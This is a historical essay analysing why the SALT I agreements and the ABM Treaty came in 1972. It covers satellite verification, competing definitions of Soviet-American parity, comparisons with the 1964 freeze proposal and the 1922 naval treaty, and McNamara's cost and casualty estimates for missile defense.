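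Satellite photographs could not show whether a closed silo held a missile, how accurate the missile was, or how many warheads it carried. Nor could they show spare missiles stored in a warehouse, and a mobile launcher could move at night. Radars and listening stations that tracked missile tests filled some of these gaps. The 1972 agreements called all such equipment "national technical means of verification".

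The limits in SALT I closely matched what satellites could observe. Satellites could reliably observe launchers but not missiles, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why negotiators shifted from freezing missiles to freezing silos and submarines. The ban on starting new silos covered work that satellites could photograph at an early stage. Satellites were usually of little help in monitoring what the Interim Agreement left out, such as the number of warheads on a missile. Bombers were an exception, because the agreement did not limit them even though they were easy to photograph.

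Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement protect this monitoring in almost identical words. Each country may use its own technical means in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. Each promises not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Neither has to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue.

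These clauses made monitoring more dependable as well as lawful, because they made interference itself a violation, much as a national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Without them, a government could have blinded a satellite and claimed that it had broken no limit on missiles. The agreements also relied on a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise suspicions about compliance or complain of unintended interference. Neither article mentions satellites, and the United States did not publicly admit that it had photographic ones until 1978.

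### Why satellites did not bring a deal in the early 1960s

The National Academies describe SALT I as a partial freeze, so it can reasonably be compared with the 1964 proposal. Coe and Vaynman go further and call the two "quite similar", except that SALT I relied on satellite monitoring and limited launchers rather than missiles. In their account, SALT I succeeded where the 1964 proposal had failed because satellites had by then made inspectors unnecessary.

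The paper's appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, so it allows fifteen years for monitoring to improve when the actual interval was eight. It also gives the launch of American spy satellites as the change in those years, but the launches began before Johnson became president. The freeze proposed in 1964 was also much broader than SALT I, so the two cases differ in what they limited as well as in how well each side could monitor the other.

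Satellites could verify some limits well before others, however, and officials knew this in 1964. That January, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a list of possible proposals for Geneva, the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Most of the proposals assumed the usual inspections. Bundy made possible exceptions for cuts in strategic weapons and a ban on deploying missile defenses, "where our own means of surveillance may be satisfactory". The list also included a freeze on producing strategic weapons, but Bundy did not exempt it from inspection.

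Distrust within the American government caused some of the later delay. In 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed that the United States give up about 700 aircraft and missile launchers over three years if the Soviet Union made comparable cuts. According to ACDA, the CIA repeated its reservations about relying on American intelligence alone, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sided with the CIA. The Chiefs also had military objections, so better photographs might not have won them over.

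Moscow also had to get used to satellites. It had rejected Open Skies as spying, and until 1963 it wanted to ban all military activity in space, which would presumably have included photography. That year, while discussing safeguards against surprise attack, Khrushchev told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that both sides could now photograph each other by satellite. He seems to have accepted this. Soviet hostility to satellites therefore explains little of the delay after 1963.

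The growth of the two arsenals may have mattered as much as better satellite monitoring. Twenty or thirty hidden missiles would have mattered more in the early 1960s than in 1972, when both forces were much larger. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, cheating had become less tempting, so the same satellites could support a deal that they could not have supported before. Coe and Vaynman do not try to separate this effect from that of better monitoring, which would be hard with only two cases.

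The test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963 support their theory better than the freeze does. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without any international control, since each country could detect such tests from outside. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. By April 1963 the Western governments wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the environments that needed no inspectors but did not ban underground tests. The governments, the year and the balance of forces were the same for both kinds of test, so the need for inspectors is a good explanation of why the treaty left underground tests out.

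Monitoring by each side's own means was thus probably necessary for a deal in this period. The Soviet Union did not accept an arms agreement with inspections on its territory until the late 1980s. Even then, the two sides had to abandon an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They settled for narrower measures, including a sensor at the gate of a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one. A similar arrangement could in theory have saved the 1964 freeze, but the Pentagon did not ask for ideas on monitoring factory gates until 1983, and the 1964 plan would have needed access to many more plants.

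American satellites could already find and count silos by 1964, so the United States could have monitored a freeze on silo construction well before 1972. The need for monitoring without inspectors cannot by itself explain the eight-year delay. A freeze also required one side to propose it and the other to want it.

### Inspectors or inferiority

The Soviet Union may instead have refused the freeze in 1964 because the United States had far more long-range weapons and a freeze would have preserved that lead. If that was the real objection, Moscow would have rejected even a freeze that satellites could police, and its complaints about inspectors were a pretext. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union also opposed the freeze because of its numerical disadvantage, but they do not weigh that motive against its objection to inspection. ACDA's history reports both the complaint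 about excessive inspection and Moscow's refusal to accept measures that preserved American superiority, but it does not indicate which mattered more.

A Soviet proposal from 1964 gives some support to this view. Under Foreign Minister Gromyko's plan, each superpower would have kept a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles until the end of general disarmament. The Americans guessed that this meant fewer than 100 delivery vehicles each. For this plan, the Soviet government was willing to let inspectors visit declared missiles at their launch sites, though it still would not let them search for hidden ones. It was more willing to admit inspectors when the two sides would end up with comparable forces.

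A remark by Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, suggests the same conclusion. In March 1964, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he described traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament". He was talking about closed nuclear plants, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the freeze. It is also consistent with the trade-off, since information about Soviet bases would be less useful to an enemy that had given up most of its missiles.

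Tsarapkin's hint that dropping inspection might help is the best evidence that the Soviet Union objected to more than the numbers, since he otherwise had no obvious reason to make it. But he may have been trying to get the Americans to give up their demand without offering anything in return, and a private hint with no counterproposal did not commit Moscow to anything.

The two motives are also hard to separate because a country with fewer weapons has more to fear from inspection, which could show an enemy exactly how few it has and where they are. Soviet negotiators made a similar argument in 1964 against an American proposal to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. They said it might endanger their security by revealing the size of their stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. By the time SALT I opened, the Soviet Union had built many more missiles and the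 Americans were moving away from inspection, so the timing of the talks does not show which change mattered more.

Soviet records from the second half of 1964 could help test the monitoring explanation. Instructions allowing Tsarapkin to bargain over a freeze without inspectors would be strong evidence for it, while a General Staff paper rejecting any freeze until Soviet forces had grown would be evidence against it. The most direct test would have been an American offer, made while the Soviet Union was still well behind, of a freeze that required no inspectors.

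ACDA drafted such an offer twice. After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, it proposed a two-year halt to the construction of new sites for land-based ICBMs and ABMs, with each country checking the other by its own means. The proposal left out sea-based missiles, partly because they were harder to verify. The Principals did not approve it. In May 1966 the agency's acting director, Adrian Fisher, sent Johnson a similar plan for an 18-month halt, with a draft letter to Kosygin. By August McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk agreed that the president should hold a meeting to discuss it, but the meeting never took place.

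## Rough parity: what it means and whether a deal required it

Johnson never offered Moscow a freeze without inspectors, so Moscow's main motive for refusing in 1964 remains uncertain. According to many accounts of SALT I, the Soviet Union refused limits because it was losing the arms race, and signed after it caught up around 1970. This explanation depends on what "parity" means. People use the word for at least three conditions, which the Soviet Union reached years apart.

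### What parity can mean

Numerical parity is a roughly equal count of some chosen item, and much of the dispute is about which item to choose. Launchers are easiest to count, but warheads do the damage. James Schlesinger, who became American defense secretary in 1973, thought neither count was good enough. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense history, he wanted the two sides to have roughly equal throw weight, the payload their missiles could lift. He called this "essential equivalence". In 1972 the Soviet Union was well ahead in throw weight because its missiles were much bigger.

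The same history defines strategic parity as assured retaliation on both sides, meaning that each country could suffer a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Parity in this sense depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a country can have it with far fewer weapons than its rival. If an American first strike had destroyed nine in ten Soviet ICBMs, it would have left three of the 30 the Soviet Union had at the end of 1962, but about 136 of the 1,361 it had at the end of 1970.

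Parity can also mean equal standing, where each government treats the other as entitled to the same weapons under the same rules. Maurer argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) that Soviet leaders rejected any arrangement that denied them the nuclear rights the United States had. He thinks the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis made them more determined not to sign anything that recorded an American lead.

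Equal standing, which force tables don't measure, may have affected the terms of the ABM Treaty. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Pentagon wanted four American missile-defense sites for each Soviet one in 1971. The American delegation later lowered its demand to two for one, while the Soviets insisted on equal numbers. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else. Equal numbers also had military value, so the Soviets' insistence is at best suggestive evidence that standing mattered.

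### When the Soviet Union caught up

These year-end figures are from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*. The American number comes first, and the last column includes the bombs and missiles that bombers carried.

| Year | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers | Bombers | All launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 203 / 30 | 144 / 72 | 1,306 / 133 | 1,653 / 235 | 3,451 / 481 |
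| 1964 | 907 / 180 | 320 / 72 | 785 / 173 | 2,012 / 425 | 4,654 / 771 |
| 1968 | 1,054 / 909 | 656 / 138 | 481 / 159 | 2,191 / 1,206 | 5,221 / 1,605 |
| 1970 | 1,054 / 1,361 | 656 / 317 | 390 / 157 | 2,100 / 1,835 | 5,239 / 2,216 |
| 1972 | 1,054 / 1,547 | 656 / 503 | 457 / 157 | 2,167 / 2,207 | 7,873 / 2,573 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, so most Soviet figures come from American estimates. For 1962, the fact sheet *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which draws on Raymond Garthoff and Robert McNamara, lists more than 6,000 American warheads and about 300 Soviet ones. That is a ratio of twenty to one, but Norris and Cochran give seven to one. Bomber counts vary too. For 1969, the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) repeats a State Department figure of 576 American bombers, while Norris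 and Cochran count 399.

The printed Soviet launcher totals are also unreliable. In several years they exceed the sum of their own columns. The correct sums match the totals in Norris, Arkin and Cochran's earlier *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. Using the faulty totals would put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States a year too soon.

With the sums corrected, the date on which the Soviet Union caught up still depends heavily on the measure.

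| Measure | First year-end with a Soviet lead |
|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1970 |
| ICBM and SLBM launchers together | 1971 |
| All launchers, including bombers | 1972 |
| SLBM launchers | 1974 |
| Bombers | None by 1987 |
| Warheads | None by 1987 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had planned to open the talks at a summit in September 1968, when the Soviet Union was still well over a hundred ICBMs short of the American total. The invasion of Czechoslovakia upset that plan, and SALT I opened in November 1969. At the end of that year the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 1,053, but the two governments had been willing to start talks before their forces were level.

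The gap in warheads, however, widened during the talks. The United States had 1,900 missile warheads at the end of 1970 and the Soviet Union 1,648. Two years later the figures were 4,028 and 2,005, because the United States had begun to deploy MIRVs. With bomber weapons included, the American lead grew from 2.4:1 to 3.1:1 over the same two years. The Pentagon's public estimates of these totals for mid-1972 were lower, at 5,700 and 2,500, partly because they credited American bombers with fewer weapons. By either set of figures, the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two sides signed.

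Assured retaliation came much earlier. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that by the signing of the test ban in August 1963, President John F. Kennedy understood that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. The Soviet Union had fewer than a hundred ICBMs at the time. Soviet generals may have felt much less secure than Kennedy thought they should, and a cautious planner might put the date nearer 1967, when the Soviet ICBM force more than doubled in a year. Even that is five years before the Moscow signing, so although assured retaliation may well have been necessary for a deal, it does not explain why the deal came in 1972.

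### The argument for equality

The case that a deal had to wait for parity has three steps:

1. The weaker side will not sign a limit that fixes it in second place.
2. The stronger side will not give up a lead that it can keep.
3. The two sides can therefore agree only when they are about equal.

This argument would nearly hold if there were only one kind of weapon and one way to count it. The weaker side would refuse any deal that preserved the gap, and the stronger side would refuse any deal that closed it. But when there are several kinds of weapon, each side may be ahead in something, and it may be unclear which side is weaker. The stronger side may also be unable to keep its lead. A leader who expects a rival to catch up has a reason to sign early, while the forces are still unequal.

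#### Will the weaker side refuse?

The Soviet record mostly fits the first premise. Moscow turned down Johnson's freeze in 1964, when the United States had nearly five times as many launchers. The United States proposed strategic arms talks in December 1966, when the Soviet Union had about a quarter as many missile launchers, and Moscow gave no clear answer for over a year. According to *SALT Treaties*, Raymond Garthoff's encyclopedia entry, Moscow stopped equivocating in May 1968, when it had numerical parity "in sight".

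The Soviet Union was approaching parity but had not reached it when it agreed to talk. It had 46 percent as many missile launchers as the United States at the end of 1967 and 61 percent at the end of 1968, so it had somewhere around half the American number when it agreed. This counts against the view that equality had to come first, but less than it seems to, because agreeing to talk did not oblige Moscow to stop building. Between the end of 1968 and the end of 1972, it roughly doubled its missile launchers, from 1,047 to 2,050.

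Soviet and American leaders could also see that the Soviet force was catching up. In a memo to Kissinger that the Nixon Foundation describes, K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff put the Soviet force at 900 ICBM launchers in 1968 and expected it to pass the American force by 1970, with between 1,100 and 1,500 launchers. Many of the silos that entered service in 1969 and 1970 were probably under construction when Moscow agreed to talk. A freeze that let both sides finish the silos they had started, as the Interim Agreement later did, would therefore have been less unequal than a comparison of working launchers alone would imply.

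Some American analysts once thought that Moscow might accept having the smaller force. The State Department's 1963 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22*, raised the possibility that the Soviets would combine missile defenses with "very effective though numerically inferior" long-range forces. Johnson's officials also expected some Soviet restraint. They were wrong about the numbers, but their expectations suggest that the first premise looked less certain then than it does now.

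The limits the two sides agreed to in 1972 are better evidence of whether a deal required parity than the date they agreed to talk. Moscow did not accept a permanent second place in anything the Interim Agreement covered. The Soviet Union was behind in bombers and warheads, but the agreement limited neither. It was also behind in working submarine launchers, but its ceiling of 950 allowed it to overtake the United States. It was ahead in ICBMs, which the agreement froze near existing numbers on both sides.

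The United States accepted a lower ceiling on launchers than the Soviet Union, at least for five years. According to the Department of Defense, the higher Soviet ceilings offset American advantages in the number of warheads, in MIRVs and in accuracy. The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, because a government can accept fewer of one weapon if it is ahead in something the deal doesn't limit. Such a trade may be hard to defend at home, however. Many American senators disliked this one, and Congress soon demanded equal ceilings in any later agreement.

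#### Will the stronger side keep its lead?

The second premise is harder to test, because the United States lost its lead in launchers without signing an agreement. It completed its force of 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles in 1967 and added no more, while the Soviet Union kept building. A president who cared above all about keeping a lead in launchers would presumably have ordered more.

Whether the United States could have kept its numerical lead is debatable. Maurer thinks the Vietnam War used up the money and political support that a longer race would have needed. But the government was also choosing to spend on quality by fitting its missiles with MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit. This fits the premise rather well, since Washington gave up a numerical lead that had become expensive while keeping the technological lead it thought it could sustain.

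American leaders still valued nuclear superiority after they had begun to doubt its military use. In November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that superior forces had let the United States have its way. The following year McNamara argued to the Senate that the test ban might increase American superiority, since the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty allowed. In Cameron's account, superiority reassured nervous allies and skeptical senators, so presidents had reasons to want it even if it would not let them win a nuclear war.

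#### Did parity bring Washington to the table?

The official American view is that a deal did require rough parity. The Department of Defense attributes Nixon's decision to join the talks to the arrival of strategic parity. *The strategic balance*, a passage from one of Nixon's foreign policy reports, describes a clear margin of American superiority that lasted until the late 1960s, when Soviet forces "approached, and in some categories exceeded, ours in numbers and capability".

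This is good evidence of how Nixon's officials explained their policy. It does not explain why the United States wanted limits, because Johnson had already asked for them twice, in 1964 and December 1966, when the United States had a large nuclear lead. At the time of the second offer, it had about five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Maurer thinks the first American proposals for strategic arms talks were partly an attempt to freeze Soviet missiles while the United States was still ahead.

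The official account's definition of parity is also a problem. If parity means that both sides can retaliate, it probably existed before Nixon took office and possibly before Johnson did. If it means equal numbers of launchers, it was arriving in 1969, but then the history should have defined it that way. By 1969, Washington could no longer count on keeping its lead in launchers, and limits had become a way to stop the Soviet Union from pulling ahead, or at least from pulling far ahead.

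### What each side expects without a deal

Both premises are about how the two sides' forces compare on the day they sign. A government deciding whether to sign is more likely to compare the deal with what it expects to happen without it.

Suppose one country has 1,700 launchers and the other has 1,000, and both expect the smaller force to reach 1,700 in three years. The country behind will reject a freeze today, while the country ahead would welcome one. Now suppose the forces are equal three years later, but everyone expects the rising country to reach 2,400. It will probably reject a freeze then too, for much the same reason. Equality alone does not make a freeze attractive. Both sides will want one only when neither expects to gain much by building more, or when they disagree about who would gain.

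By 1972 something like this had happened with ICBMs. The Soviet force grew by 308 in 1970, by 150 in 1971 and by only 36 in 1972, while the American force had not grown for five years. Each side froze a program that was largely complete. The Soviet submarine force was still growing by more than 90 launchers a year, and the agreement set its ceiling high enough to allow years of further building. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports critics' complaint that arms control negotiations simply ratify whatever balance already exists, and the complaint is largely right about the Interim Agreement.

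The two governments may therefore have stopped because each had enough launchers, and they happened to reach that point at about the same time. Rough equality would then be a by-product. The table of forces is not enough to distinguish this from the parity explanation, since either would produce similar numbers. But the Americans stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and stayed there while the Soviets passed them, which is easier to understand if they were counting what they needed rather than what Moscow had.

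Countries with unequal forces can also agree to equal limits. A common ceiling of 1,054 ICBMs at the end of 1967 would have let the Soviet Union build another 353, instead of the more than 800 it built without a ceiling. Such a deal would have given Moscow formal equality and left Washington better off than it was in 1972. It is unclear whether either government would have signed it, and American military leaders would have had to agree in advance to lose a lead they still hoped to keep. But the parity argument holds only if such a deal was impossible, and it is hard to see why it was.

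### The unequal navies of 1922

Fifty years before SALT I, the United States and Japan signed an arms agreement with explicitly unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, then the main measure of a navy, and allowed the United States and Britain ten tons each for every six of Japan's. By the end of 1968, the Soviet Union had about six missile launchers for every ten American ones, which was coincidentally close to the same ratio.

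Japan accepted the smaller number in return for an American promise not to fortify U.S. bases in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have had difficulty fighting near Japan. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this as a trade that gave the United States an advantage in total tonnage and Japan an advantage in the waters it cared about most. Relative industrial strength also shaped the ratio. The United States could build more ships than Japan, so Japan had reason to fear that an open race would leave it with less than six-tenths of the American fleet.

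The 1922 treaty shows that rivals can agree on unequal numbers. It is weaker evidence that Moscow could have signed a deal in 1964, for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union was gaining on the United States in the 1960s and expected to keep gaining, whereas Japan had more to fear from a race. Second, the obvious counterpart to the promise about Pacific bases would have been an American offer to remove the bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers that could reach Soviet territory. Washington refused even to count these bombers in SALT I because, according to FAS, they helped protect its allies from Soviet medium-range missiles. The bargaining in 1922 was much simpler because the American bases at issue were on the United States' own islands.

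An unequal agreement may also be less likely to last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. They had lasted fourteen years, which is fairly long for an arms agreement, and much else had changed in Japan by then, so the ratio was not the only cause. Still, a country that accepts a limit because it expects to lose an arms race has less reason to keep it once it thinks it could do better.

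### Arms control for advantage

Most early accounts of SALT I started from the theory of Schelling and Halperin, in which rivals limit weapons to make deterrence safer. On that view parity matters because it gives both sides a secure force and a common interest in keeping things that way. Several historians have since found in declassified American records that many of Nixon's officials instead wanted an agreement that would restrain Soviet strengths without restricting American ones.

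Kissinger's May 1969 memo to Nixon shows that he wanted both. He wrote that an agreement could freeze the balance in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was more intent on staying ahead. He told Nixon privately that the United States could do so under SALT I by making its missiles more accurate, at little cost, because "we have the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union". Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, cared more about stability. *Negotiating Primacy* uses Maurer's labels for the two camps, "cooperative" and "competitive" arms controllers, and describes Nixon as privately skeptical about basing stability on mutual vulnerability.

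Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, makes the fullest case for this reading. He argues that American leaders used the talks both to cooperate and to steer the nuclear competition toward areas where the United States had the advantage. Rough parity in numbers helped because, as Maurer had argued earlier, it let them call an agreement fair in public while they went on improving accuracy and adding warheads. On this account, parity made a deal easier to present and defend, so it would be a contributing factor rather than a necessary condition.

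Cameron agrees that Washington kept seeking a nuclear edge, but he sees that edge as a way to help keep American allies loyal. He thinks both superpowers used arms control to protect their dominant position against a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to poorer countries and growing unrest among their own allies. Without allied loyalty, this wider arrangement would have failed. The superpowers shared these worries long before their launcher counts were equal, and they signed the test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But neither treaty limited their own missiles, so neither is a direct test of the parity argument.

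Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) disputes the theory of the "nuclear revolution", which holds that a country certain to be able to retaliate gains little from further competition. If governments behaved that way, the race should have cooled once both sides had assured retaliation, regardless of how many launchers each had. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green refutes a straw-man version of the theory, but values his archival material on the "sometimes surreal" debates over nuclear forces inside three American administrations. That material matters most here because it suggests that officials kept caring about relative numbers and quality even when, according to the theory, they no longer needed to.

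The competitive reading also has limits. Records of what Laird wanted do not prove that his wishes decided the outcome, and he lost the argument over unequal missile-defense sites. The evidence on Soviet motives is much thinner. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes it as limited and mixed, although the paper finds some reason to believe that Moscow was also seeking a margin of superiority.

#### How much inequality a deal can bear

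*The Purposes of Arms Control* suggests several ways the two sides could agree even if both were after an advantage. One side may misjudge the deal, or a politically weak leader may accept poor terms to get an agreement. Each side may gain in a different area, as in 1922. Or the two may disagree about the future, so both sign believing that time is on their side. SALT I looks like a mixture of the last two. Moscow got more launchers and the right to improve them, while Washington got more warheads and expected its technology to stay ahead.

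In a 2020 memo for a workshop held by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), Maurer wrote that great powers can make such deals only when there is "a symmetry in the capabilities to be limited". Large and obvious asymmetries make talks "all but impossible", because the side that is behind would rather leave the weapon unlimited and try to catch up. (The introduction to the memos drops the space and prints "asymmetry", which nearly reverses his meaning.) He therefore thought China had virtually no reason to discuss strategic forces with the United States while its own forces were so much smaller.

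Together, Maurer's writings suggest that a deal needs roughly comparable forces in the weapon it limits, but that the two sides can have different strengths elsewhere to trade. This claim is more careful than "limits need equality" and fits 1964 and 1972 reasonably well, but it is also looser. The Soviet Union had 38 percent more launchers than the United States under the Interim Agreement, and Maurer gives no figure for how large an asymmetry must be to prevent a deal. Without one, we could easily judge whether a gap was too large by whether the talks failed.

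#### Superiority at a lower price

In reply to Cameron and Maurer, Coe and Vaynman use the logic of bargaining to argue that a belief in nuclear superiority cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree, because a government that holds this belief should still prefer to get superiority as cheaply as possible. Suppose two countries have 1,000 and 500 missiles, and a race would take them to 2,000 and 1,000. The stronger country would have twice as many missiles either way, so both could save money by signing at their current numbers. In principle, the stronger one could offer the weaker one a concession on some other dispute in return for signing. Coe and Vaynman think the real obstacle is monitoring.

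This is a good answer to the second premise. A stronger side that wants to keep its lead has no reason to reject a treaty that preserves it for less money, as Johnson's freeze would have done. The argument is a weaker answer to the first premise, because building up can make the weaker side safer even if the ratio stays the same. A country with 500 missiles might not be able to retaliate after an attack, but with 1,000 it might, even if its rival had also doubled its force. The two sides may also disagree about how the race would end, and a government that expects to draw level in a few years would need a large concession over Berlin or trade to persuade it. It is also unclear what concession would compensate Soviet leaders who minded being publicly ranked second.

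Parity in launchers therefore looks like a strong contributing factor. The Soviet Union was very unlikely to freeze its missiles at a fifth or a quarter of the American number, and by about 1970 that objection no longer applied. But equality was not strictly necessary, and the Soviet delegation's behavior suggests it was not Moscow's main goal. After the first attempts at a comprehensive agreement failed, according to FAS, the Soviets proposed limiting only missile defenses and leaving offensive weapons for later. The Americans, who were losing their lead in launchers, insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well.

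## Missile defense and the American debate of 1966 to 1970

Americans had been arguing since 1966 about the missile defenses that the Soviet Union later offered to limit. That year the Soviets were building interceptors around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an American system to protect 25 cities, and Congress voted money to prepare for one. McNamara, still defense secretary, opposed it. He worked out most of the arguments that later justified the ABM Treaty, and in September 1967 he used several of them in a speech announcing that the United States would build a missile defense.

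### How the defense was supposed to work

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, described two weaknesses in Nike-Zeus, the Army's first design. The interceptor was slow, so it had to take off long before an enemy warhead reached the atmosphere. In space, a light decoy keeps pace with a real warhead because there is no air to slow it, and a radar may be unable to tell them apart. The radars also had to turn mechanically from one target to the next, so a few warheads arriving together could overwhelm them. The Army planned to fire three interceptors at every incoming missile.

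Nike-X, which replaced Zeus in the early 1960s, had fixed radars that steered their beams electronically, so they could follow many objects at once. It also had Sprint, an interceptor that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds. With a missile that fast, the defenders could wait until the attack entered the atmosphere, where the air slows light decoys much more than heavy warheads. But Sprint could protect only the area within about 25 miles of its launch site. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground farther out and let the wind carry the fallout into a defended city.

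In 1965 the Pentagon added Spartan, which had a range of more than 400 nautical miles and would destroy warheads in space with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion. About a dozen Spartan batteries could cover the whole country, though thinly. Against an attack, the complete system would work like this:

1. Long-range radars find the incoming objects and calculate their paths.
2. Spartans destroy as many as they can above the atmosphere.
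3. The air separates the lighter decoys from the remaining warheads.
4. Sprints destroy those warheads at between 5,000 and 100,000 feet.

Because Spartan worked in space, it brought back the problem of decoys. Nuclear explosions at high altitude also create regions that radar cannot penetrate, and McNamara did not know how many the Soviets would need to blind the long-range radars. The defenders' own warheads could have the same effect. Programmers would have to anticipate every form an attack might take, and no one could test the system against a large attack except in a computer simulation. Even if everything worked, the attacker could send more warheads than the defenders had interceptors.

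### The price of one more warhead

McNamara's memorandum includes prices for a version of Nike-X that would have defended 50 cities. Its 1,200 Spartan missiles would cost $1.7 billion, or about $1.4 million each, and its 7,300 Sprint missiles would cost $3.1 billion, or about $425,000 each. The radars would cost more than twice as much as all the missiles.

Suppose the defenders fire two Spartans at every object that might be a warhead. One more Soviet warhead then costs them about $2.8 million in interceptors. If it arrives with nine convincing decoys, they need 20 Spartans, which cost about $28 million. Sprint has too short a range for a missile in Boston to protect Chicago, and the attacker can aim the extra warhead at any of the 50 cities. The defenders therefore need two more Sprints at every city, or 100 missiles, which cost more than $42 million. The prices are McNamara's, but the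 two shots and nine decoys are hypothetical. The defenders could save money by leaving some cities out, but McNamara expected residents of Tampa and Sacramento to object to paying taxes to protect New York.

McNamara's own comparison was less one-sided. He estimated how much the Soviet Union would have to spend on new mobile ICBMs to cancel out an American missile defense. His estimate depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill after an American first strike.

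| American deaths that Moscow thinks will deter | Soviet cost of offsetting $1 of American defense |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

In McNamara's figures, offense was cheaper than defense only if Moscow would settle for fewer than 44 million American deaths, although people often reduce this argument to a rule that offense is cheaper. However, he also warned that the American system would probably cost 50 to 100 percent more than he had estimated. If American costs doubled and Soviet costs did not, offense would be cheaper at every level of deaths he listed.

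McNamara put more weight on Soviet determination than on the ratio. He thought the Soviets could afford to restore their ability to retaliate and called it a "virtual certainty" that they would. His projections for 1976 show how much depended on the Soviet response.

| American defense | Deaths if the Soviets strike first | Deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 80 million |
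| 25 cities, no Soviet reaction | 15 million | 15 million |
| 50 cities, no Soviet reaction | 10 million | 5 million |
| 25 cities, 200 more Soviet missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
| 50 cities, 650 more Soviet missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

All the deaths in the table are American.

### Why a shield might make war more likely

Critics of missile defense argued that it was destabilizing, partly because it would prompt the other side to build more missiles. The best evidence at the time was American behavior. The United States sped up work on Poseidon and went ahead with Minuteman III in case the Moscow system grew into a national one. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the scientists who opposed the American system, fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow had given the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of warheads. But the Soviet ICBM force grew by about half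 in 1969 and 1970, when the United States had no working missile defense. A ban on defenses could remove one reason to build missiles, but the Soviet Union clearly had others.

The other argument was that a missile defense gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its enemy has 200 perfect interceptors. If the country fires first, 800 missiles get through. If the enemy fires first and destroys 800 missiles on the ground, the interceptors can stop the remaining 200. In a crisis, the country without the defense might therefore fire first for fear that its missiles would be useless if it waited.

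McNamara's projections partly support this, though the danger came more from what the Soviets might fear than from what Americans stood to gain by striking first. With 50 defended cities and no Soviet reaction, Soviet retaliation would have killed 5 million Americans instead of 80 million, which would have alarmed Soviet planners. But the American incentive to strike first would not obviously have grown. Striking first instead of second would have saved 20 million American lives without the defense and only 5 million with it, because the defense would already have saved most of the others.

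That fear had some basis. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

Defending missile silos is much less of a problem than defending cities, since it protects a country's ability to retaliate without protecting its people. McNamara calculated that if the Soviet threat in 1974 was greater than American intelligence expected, about 90 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack without a defense and 280 with one. But silo defenses could use the same radars and interceptors as city defenses, so the other side could not be sure which it was looking at.

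### Sentinel and the suburbs

McNamara's 1966 draft recommended against defending cities from the Soviet Union. It recommended a light system, costing about $4 billion, to defend against China and accidental launches. It also recommended talks with Moscow to limit missile defenses. China had no ICBMs yet, but McNamara calculated that the light system could prevent all 5 million deaths that 25 Chinese missiles might cause, and 9 million of the 10 million that 75 might cause.

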